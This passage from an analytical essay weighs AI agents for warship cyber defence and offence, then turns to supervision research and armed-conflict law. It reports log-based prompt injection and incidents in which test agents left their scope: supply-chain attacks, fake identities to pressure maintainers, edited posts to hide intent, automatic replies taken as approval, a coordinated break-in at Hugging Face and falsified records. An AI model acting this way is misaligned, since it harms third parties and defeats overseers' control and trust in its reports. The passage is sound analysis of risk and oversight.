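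The result about summaries weakens the case for having software recommend actions while a person decides. An engineer who must approve every action may know little about the attack beyond what is in the summary. If an intrusion is described there as routine maintenance, he will probably refuse the right response.

*LogJack* (2026) tested agents that read logs to fix faults in cloud computing systems, which is a different job from network defence. Each of eight models faced 160 trials with planted text. The text took control of Llama 3.3 in 86.2 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

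Susceptibility varies a great deal between models, and newer ones may resist better. But a silent ship has to carry its model on board, so a navy would have to test the model it can carry. Llama 3.3, which at 70 billion parameters is below the size that the CIMSEC article rules out, was the most susceptible of the models tested.

Even with no failures in 160 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent. At that rate, an intruder who planted text in 100 separate log entries would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

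*LogJack* found that scanning the logs for planted text failed because the normal formatting of a log disguised it. Checking the agent's commands before they ran worked better, because many dangerous commands have a recognisable form, but it was still only partly effective. On a ship, some harmful commands would look proper, such as an order to contain a healthy controller. A ban on certain actions, like the masks in the IPMSRL experiments, would hold regardless of what was in the logs, provided separate software enforced it.

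### Training against attackers that adapt

Developers can also try to make the agent harder to fool by training it against better attackers. In *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) notes that defensive agents usually train against predictable, logical attackers. This matters because the opponent affects what a defender learns. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) examined entries to a public contest in simulated network defence and found that the defenders' strategies varied with the attacker's.

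BAE Systems, a British defence company, treats the problem as a game between attacker and defender. Its method trains successive generations of both and produces a weighted mix of defenders. The weights come from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes a standard procedure of this type, called double oracle. The procedure starts with a few strategies for each side and calculates the equilibrium among them. It then searches for the attack that does best against the current mix of defenders and the defence that does best against the current mix of attackers. If either is new, the procedure adds it to the pool and repeats the calculation and search.

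Suppose an intruder can reach the frigate's chilled-water plant through a console or a maintenance laptop, and the defender can watch only one at a time. An unwatched attack causes a loss of 20 through the console or 5 through the laptop, and a watched attack causes none. These figures are also invented. If the defender always watches the console, the attacker learns to use the laptop, then goes back to the console when the defender switches. The procedure ends with a defender that watches the console 80 per cent of the time. The expected loss is then 4 by either route (0.2 × 20 or 0.8 × 5), so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

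This is better than always watching the console, which would lose 5. Frazer-Nash Consultancy describes BAE's approach as minimising exploitability, meaning how much a well-chosen attack can gain against the defender. In the example the defender has reached the minimum, but the ship still loses 4 on average each time. If the game leaves out a third route, such as a forgotten USB port, the defender never watches it and the ship loses the full 20 when an attack comes that way.

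The mathematical guarantee also requires finding the exact best attack and best defence in each round. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* explains that this is impractical in large cyber games, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate them. When the simulated attacker stops improving, the defender may be strong, or the attacker's training may have missed a better attack. Adding more opponents makes a missed attack less likely but can't rule it out.

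A mixed defence has an advantage against espionage. In the example, an enemy who steals the software and learns that the agent watches the console 80 per cent of the time still can't push the expected loss above 4, as long as he doesn't know which route it is watching at that moment. But the agent has to respond differently to the same alert at different times, so the crew would find it harder to tell a deliberate variation from a fault.

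## Offensive agents and self-spreading malware in tests and real incidents

Unlike a defensive agent, which works on a network that its own navy can map, offensive software has to work on other people's networks. The best-known example of what can go wrong there is NotPetya, malware that spread out of Ukraine in June 2017. Attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya contained no AI. Once inside a network, it followed fixed rules to copy itself from one computer to the next and made each one unusable.

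The Danish shipping company Maersk used the accounting program in Ukraine, and the malware spread from there through the company's worldwide network. Maersk's ships kept sailing, but many of its port terminals lost the computers they needed to load and unload ships. Maersk estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million, and its chairman later said staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The White House assessed the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

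Ukraine was the apparent target. Outsiders can't tell whether the attackers failed to foresee the wider spread or accepted it. They had tampered with a program without knowing how its users' networks connected to the rest of the world, so they could hardly have predicted the damage accurately.

If an attacker slightly underestimates how connected companies are, malware can do far more damage than he expects. Suppose each infected company passes the malware to an average of *R* others. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak reaches an average of 1/(1 − *R*) companies before it dies out. An attacker who estimates *R* at 0.5 expects to hit two companies. If links he can't see raise *R* to 0.9, the average is ten, and at 1 or above the outbreak may keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable companies. These figures are invented, but no attacker can work out the real ones without a map of other people's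 networks.

Malware can limit its damage by checking what system it is on. Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread beyond their targets, but Stuxnet did physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of centrifuge controls. NotPetya made no comparable check. An AI agent could in principle check more cleverly, for example by reading the documents on a computer to work out who owns it. It could also find routes that nobody had programmed, which would make its spread harder to predict. Cichocki reports a warning from security researchers that self-spreading malware in maritime logistics may soon use AI to keep rewriting its own code. Detectors that look for known traces, including those used by bystanders it reached by mistake, would then have trouble finding it.

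### What current agents can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the offensive ability of advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company's office network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, AISI had reported that two OpenAI models finished a much harder range in every completed run.

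| Range | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos, May 2026 | about 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
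| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts for Zero Energy and explains that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The May results are less certain because Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports them without confirming them against AISI's own account. This uncertainty matters because Cooling Tower is the range most like a ship's machinery.

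The rise from 3 to 6 may be partly luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the newer one would still have at least three more successes than the older one more than one time in ten. Luck can't plausibly explain the results on Zero Energy. With 95 per cent confidence, a model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 has a true success rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions.

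The test conditions favoured the attacker. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog's summary of the April test, notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models weren't penalised for setting off alerts. Zero Energy did have automatic protection on its computers. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, one of Windows' main security features was off, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation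 or evade a capable security team.

A frigate with no cyber specialists aboard has no such team either. Haigh also advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. Many of a warship's controllers fit that description, and the ship can't run its engines without them.

Zero Energy also measures how long an attack by an agent takes, which the naval essays on speed did not. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Individual steps may take seconds, but a defender who noticed the early ones would have had hours to react. This advantage for defenders may not last, since the time fell by almost two-thirds between the two versions, and AISI expects that better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results further.

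Cyber ranges are artificial, but the security company Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra, so the improvement isn't confined to networks that examiners built.

None of this shows that an agent could operate inside a warship that isn't transmitting. An agent cut off from any data centre would have to bring its own model and computing power, and GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73.1 million tokens (chunks of text) in its median run. But models that anyone can download and run are improving. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

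### Scope in a simulated test

A navy also has to know whether an agent will attack only what its operators tell it to attack. In September 2026 AISI published a test of this on GPT-6 Astra, carried out before OpenAI released the model. The model's task was a security test with a defined scope, and the simulation also included an imitation internet that AISI had not authorised it to attack.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software before others install it, which is how NotPetya reached its first victims. Astra invented false identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews,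 and sent malicious code to open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes.

AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, so these rates don't apply to the product customers use. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The rates could be too high if this made it less cautious, or too low if it made it more cautious.

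AISI also rewrote the instructions to state clearly that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore a safeguard only if someone with authority answers each request and the agent stops when no one does. At sea, where a link may fail for hours, an agent would often have to wait, and its operators would be tempted to let it proceed without an answer.

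OpenAI's safety documents report that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model is less likely to take destructive actions in browsing and office work. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, argues that independent findings cast doubt on OpenAI's claims of improvement. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model may respect limits when writing ordinary software and break them when its task is to attack. A navy therefore can't rely on good behaviour in office work as evidence of how an offensive agent will behave.

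### Nineteen actions on the live internet

AISI had already seen such behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI's account, AISI authorised the agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of data that proves success. The instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools.

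AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

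AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. They found it through general security monitoring because the tests themselves were not monitored as they ran. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. The programmer Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers.

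His criticism is fair, since AISI had misconfigured some of the instructions, which led the agents to wrongly conclude that they could not succeed within scope. But it doesn't fully explain the incident, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The overall figure was 10 runs in 122, about 8 per cent, but it varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in 44. The rate for Mythos 5 isn't reliable, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

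### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had authorised the agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must write a working attack on a given piece of software and retrieve a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no access to the open internet.

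METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, sent investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

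Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

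In their reasoning, the agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. One agent held back for that reason until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent then treated that message as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs the company missed or failed to act on. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI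 noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

The agents ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products, and OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI now estimates that its usual product set-up can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and it improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, so they are weaker evidence about a different kind of future incident.

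Reconstructing events afterwards was difficult too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. A commander trying to establish what an offensive agent had done would face the same difficulty and would also lack access to the enemy's computers.

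### Three organisations and a misconfigured test

In late July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own cyber tests. Help Net Security attributes this to a misconfiguration that left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet instead of isolated from it.

In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

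### From commercial tests to naval operations

None of these tests and incidents was a naval operation, and most of the agents were trying to pass a test. To see how the findings might apply to naval operations, suppose the frigate's navy wants to stop enemy warships from refuelling. It puts an agent into the network of the enemy's naval fuel depot with instructions to keep the pumps out of action for two days.

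The navy knows the depot's network only from intelligence, which may be months old. The pumps might share a maintenance contractor with a civilian port, a connection like the one that carried NotPetya to Maersk. The agent's task may also be impossible, like the unsolvable tasks given to other agents. If the depot's staff have disconnected the pumps from the network, the agent can't reach them by the intended route. It might then try the contractor's software updates, which would also go to the port.

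The goal also doesn't specify how the agent should confirm that the pumps have stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted from a search for information about how success would be judged. An agent at the depot might break into the port's cameras or a tanker company's records to find out whether ships were still taking on fuel. Those systems might belong to neutral companies.

Late discovery would probably be a worse problem in a naval operation. AISI and OpenAI took days or weeks to understand what their agents were doing, even though they owned the computers the agents ran on. A navy can't monitor an enemy's network in the same way, and every report the agent sends back could expose it. The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project seeks attack agents that report back as little as possible, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

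Other features of these tests and incidents may not apply to naval operations. The commercial agents had general-purpose computers and could write or download whatever tools they needed, while a naval agent might carry only a few approved tools. Intelligence staff can study one target for months, whereas AISI and OpenAI were running large batches of tests. Commanders must approve a military operation, and lawyers can consider the attackers' legal duties towards civilians in advance. A navy that plans this carefully would probably avoid several of the mistakes that made the July incidents possible, such as open internet access with nobody watching.

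Authorisation has a weakness here, though, because the commander approves the pumps as a target but the agent chooses its route to them after release. AISI had also set a written scope in advance, but the agents' internet access let them go beyond it.

### Whether tighter limits would be enough

Defenders of offensive agents can point out that most runs stayed within scope, including 112 of 122 in AISI's July tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a broader AISI study in which five models broke the rules of cyber tasks in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. Many of these violations were shortcuts inside the test and would have harmed nobody.

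Even a low violation rate per run adds up over many runs. At 7.8 per cent, ten independent operations would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one violation. But these figures can't be applied to a navy, whose agents would have different tools, instructions and targets. The incidents show that capable agents can leave their scope without anyone ordering them to, but not how often this would happen in naval use, because nobody has counted comparable naval operations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's list of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That list can't provide a rate either, because it leaves out the uneventful runs.

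The stronger reply is that military users can set tighter limits. Some obvious ones are easy to set, such as an expiry time, a short list of permitted tools and an instruction to stop if the task proves impossible, which OpenAI is now training its models to do. The better limits don't depend on the agent following instructions. For example, a separate program could check every command against a list of permitted devices and block those aimed at any other device.

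AISI and OpenAI can apply such limits from outside by restricting what their test networks connect to, but a navy can't restrict an enemy fuel depot's network in the same way. The navy's checking program would have to travel with the agent and run on a captured computer, where the agent might be able to interfere with it. OpenAI's technical report advises defenders to assume that models may attack the controls on them.

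A list of permitted devices also requires the navy to know in advance which devices belong to the depot. A better map of those devices would make the agent safer, but it would also reduce the navy's need for an agent that can navigate on its own. With a poor map, the list would either leave out a controller that the agent has to reach or include one that also serves the civilian port.

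## Accident reports and studies of human supervision

When written limits can't cover every situation an agent may meet, the usual remedy is to have a person supervise it. The best naval evidence on how well people do this comes from two accidents in which the equipment still worked but the crew acted on a false belief. Neither involved AI or a cyber attack, so they are evidence only about how people and machines share control.

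### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from testimony and data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system.

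The mistake probably began with an equipment setting. An operator interrogated the aircraft's transponder and briefly received a military code that Iranian F-14s used. He had set the equipment to the range of the airfield, and the setting didn't follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but only one officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner.

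Shortly before the captain fired, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The petty officer who made most of these reports had a display that showed the climb. So did the captain's adviser on air defence, who passed the reports on without checking. General Crist, the regional commander who endorsed the findings, blamed stress, fatigue and "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject data that doesn't fit what they expect. He thought the last false report might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude alone had determined the captain's decision to fire.

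Later accounts give the ship's computer a larger role in the shootdown. Vincennes first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides had given it. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that the computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. Jatho and Kroll also attribute the false report to a reused track number.

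The official log partly supports this story. It shows the British destroyer HMS Manchester using track number 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on Vincennes selecting that track for five seconds. The track's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that Vincennes later reported for the airliner, which was actually flying at about 385. The similar speeds suggest that the reused number misled someone, but they don't explain why several people reported a descent, and General Crist's explanation doesn't rely on them.

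When the findings leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they faulted the operators, not Aegis. Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed", but he also pointed out that its large screens couldn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and asked for better displays. A correct number on a small display is of limited use if a frightened crew doesn't look at it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to modify the displays and to test operators psychologically.

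The captain of Sides, which had less advanced radar but was not in a gun battle, judged that the aircraft was no threat. According to Cox, he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he didn't pass on his assessment.

### USS John S. McCain

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the busy Singapore Strait, and ten of its sailors died. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary of the American accident board's investigation, describes how one sailor at the helm was controlling both the steering and the engines' thrust, so the captain ordered a second sailor to share the work. While the crew were transferring thrust control to the neighbouring station, somebody accidentally transferred steering control there too.

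The helmsman then believed the ship had lost steering, although it was available the whole time. The crew made matters worse by leaving the two throttles at different settings, which helped to turn the ship. Sailors in the steering compartment at the stern also briefly put the rudder to port, towards the tanker.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The headline of Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* exaggerates a real problem. PassageMaker reprints the board's finding that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and Professional Mariner reports that the Navy decided to replace such screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls.

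More manual control would not necessarily have been safer. The steering was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidentally transferring control. The NTSB recommended that crews use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

The imagined frigate could have a similar accident, because its crew can run the machinery from any console. If the defensive agent isolated the console an engineer was using, the engineer might conclude that the chilled-water plant had failed and send someone to restart it by hand while another console was still controlling it.

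### How supervision goes wrong

The McCain's helmsman experienced mode confusion, which means misunderstanding what state a system is in or who is controlling it. Automation bias is a different problem, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The captain of Sides, who deferred to a system he couldn't see, is a better example of automation bias than the crew of Vincennes, whom writers often cite. The Vincennes crew disbelieved, or never read, their system's correct altitude readings.

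*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained watchkeepers might do better, but the experiment shows that an aid that is usually right can make people worse at noticing what it misses.

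*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how operators gradually lose skill when a machine normally does the work. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the rest, which are often the hardest. Operators must also take over when the machine fails. They get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, so the operators of a very reliable system may need the most training. On the frigate, an engineer who last ran the chilled-water plant by hand two years ago would have to do it during an attack.

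In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary on army command systems, Pfaff (2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is possible, but only if attention falls enough to outweigh the reduction in errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 90 per cent of them, so that 10 get through. A better agent makes only 20 errors. If the supervisor now catches 40 per cent, 12 get through and the ship is worse off. If the supervisor catches 60 per cent, only 8 get through. Pfaff offers no measurements that would show which case is more realistic.

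### Who trusts the machine too much

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a test of national-security decisions in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also mattered. The participants were members of the public, not officers, but the result gives reason to doubt that a short familiarisation course would make a crew appropriately sceptical.

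Organisations can also encourage excessive trust in automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can engage targets automatically. CSET argues that the Army's practice leaned towards trusting the system, while the Navy's leaned towards human judgement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

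The comparison makes it plausible that training and doctrine affect how people use similar automation. It can't show how large the effect is, because the two systems faced different threats in different airspace. The shooting down of Flight 655 also shows that the Navy's preference for human judgement doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Cyber defence has the added difficulty that attacks are rare. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave each participant 300 emails to handle, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. An attack was most likely to succeed when only 1 per cent of the emails were attacks. The task was ordinary office work without an AI adviser, but a watchkeeper supervising a good agent would also be looking for rare errors. An enemy could make an attack harder to catch by staying quiet for months beforehand.

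### When the attack is faster than the watchkeeper

Even an attentive supervisor can be too slow. Suppose the malware on the frigate's console will reach the chilled-water controller in 40 seconds. The software raises an alert after 5 seconds, and an engineer needs three minutes to notice it, understand it and approve a response. The malware reaches the controller more than two minutes before the engineer approves the response. Even if training cut the engineer's time to one minute, the approval would come 25 seconds too late.

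The delays also add up to nine minutes if the engineer has to separately approve containing the console, cleaning it and returning it to service. The malware may reach the controller before he agrees to isolate the console, and isolating the console would then no longer contain it.

Requiring a quicker answer may remove the check that approval was supposed to provide. General Crist estimated that the captain of Vincennes had less than a minute for his actual decision. In that time, nobody senior looked at a number already on a display. An engineer who has to answer in 20 seconds will probably approve whatever the agent proposes.

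Approval can still work against a slower attack. If the malware needs ten minutes to reach the controller, the engineer has time to approve isolating the console and send someone to look at the plant. AI agents' attacks on AISI's hardest test network took many hours, so a person could have approved responses to the early steps if anyone had detected them. Whether approval works depends on how much time remains after the first credible alert, which a crew can't know in advance.

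### Alternatives to approving each action

A captain can approve limits on an AI agent before an attack. For example, the captain might allow it to block connections and isolate consoles during a patrol but forbid it to touch the propulsion or the chilled-water plant. The agent can then respond within seconds, under limits the captain has had hours to consider.

Limits set in advance can be wrong for a case nobody considered. Standing orders in the Gulf in 1988 told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and the airliner received that label before anyone had assessed it. General Crist had the rule corrected afterwards. Limits can also go out of date during a patrol. If the frigate goes into action and nobody changes the agent's settings, the agent will keep following rules meant for quiet conditions, much as the equipment on Vincennes kept interrogating the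 airfield.

A navy could instead allow the agent to take only reversible actions. For example, the agent could block a connection for ten minutes, after which the block would lapse unless an engineer renewed it. Most mistakes would then have only brief effects. But restoring a connection doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime, and ten minutes without cooling could shut down the radar during a missile attack. Reversible actions may also not be enough to remove malware from a controller.

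The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. The malware can spread again if the block lapses, but if the block stays in place, a false alarm keeps the connection down while the crew are busiest.

A person with the power to stop the agent can catch only errors that last long enough to notice or that repeat, such as restarting the same pump again and again. The captain of Vincennes used a similar arrangement with his officers, called "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. General Crist observed that this made the captain rely even more on what his adviser told him. An engineer whose only information about the attack comes from the agent would depend on it just as much.

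Stopping an agent can also do damage. An agent that halts halfway through reloading a controller may leave the controller unusable, and the McCain's crew made their situation worse by taking control in several places at once. A stop command would therefore have to return the equipment to a known state, and the crew would have to practise using it.

People can review the agent's actions afterwards without time pressure, which may prevent a second mistake though not the first. After the McCain collision, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. But review depends on good records. The first reports from Vincennes described a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet, and investigators learned that this was wrong mainly from the Aegis recordings. A defensive agent's records would need to be out of reach of both the agent and an intruder. A ship under emission control couldn't send them ashore in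 time to warn the rest of the fleet.

These arrangements work better in combination. Within limits the captain has set, the agent could block the infected console's connections for ten minutes, which would give the engineer the three minutes he needs. The agent would need the engineer's approval for anything harder to undo, such as reloading the controller. This works only if the block stops the malware. An enemy could also set off repeated false alarms, so that the engineer spent the whole battle renewing or lifting blocks.

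### Whether teams do better than either alone

Jatho and Kroll claim that good teams of people and machines can outperform either alone. Their example is chess, in which weak players with computer help have beaten both top grandmasters and top programs. But those results come from an earlier generation of programs, and newer ones are so strong that a human partner probably adds much less.

Broader evidence on combining people with AI is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt performance when the AI was better. It also tended to hurt performance on tasks that involved making a decision, as a supervisor must.

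Jatho and Kroll describe a hypothetical system that identifies targets with 98 per cent accuracy and an operator who does so with 88 per cent, and ask whether the operator would question the system under fire. If there are only two possible answers and their errors are independent, the two will disagree in about 13.5 per cent of cases, and the system will be right in 87 per cent of those. Accuracy falls to 88 per cent if the operator always insists on his own answer, and stays at 98 per cent if he always defers, in which case he contributes nothing.

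He can improve on 98 per cent only if he can tell when to overrule the machine, which usually requires information the machine lacks. On the frigate, a good team would therefore send the engineer to inspect the pump instead of asking him to check the agent's reading of the network logs.

Pfaff likewise wants armed forces to judge the whole system of people and machines, not just the model's reliability. In *AI Safety*, a report by the research organisation CNA, Lewis (2019) urged the US Navy to run regular experiments with human-machine teams. He wanted crews neither to trust AI too much nor to refuse to use it.

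Frazer-Nash reports that, for Britain's ARCD programme, the company Tulpa interviewed more than ten military stakeholders to identify what users would need, and planned a range of prototypes to get their feedback. Interviews and feedback can show what watchkeepers want from an agent, but people are poor judges of their own vigilance. Researchers could test vigilance more directly by planting a few errors among thousands of correct decisions and counting how many a tired crew caught in time.

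## Law and official policy on human control

How closely people must supervise an agent is a legal question as well as a practical one. The law of armed conflict limits attacks by any means, including through computer networks. The most detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the core principles as binding custom.

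Three duties bear on a cyber attack:

- Distinction means aiming only at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian.
- Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.
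- Precautions are practical steps to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and choose methods that limit civilian harm. They must call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

The Protocol does not require a person to approve each step of an attack. But these duties fall on people, so a commander who launches an agent still has to meet them.

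### An agent in a shared port

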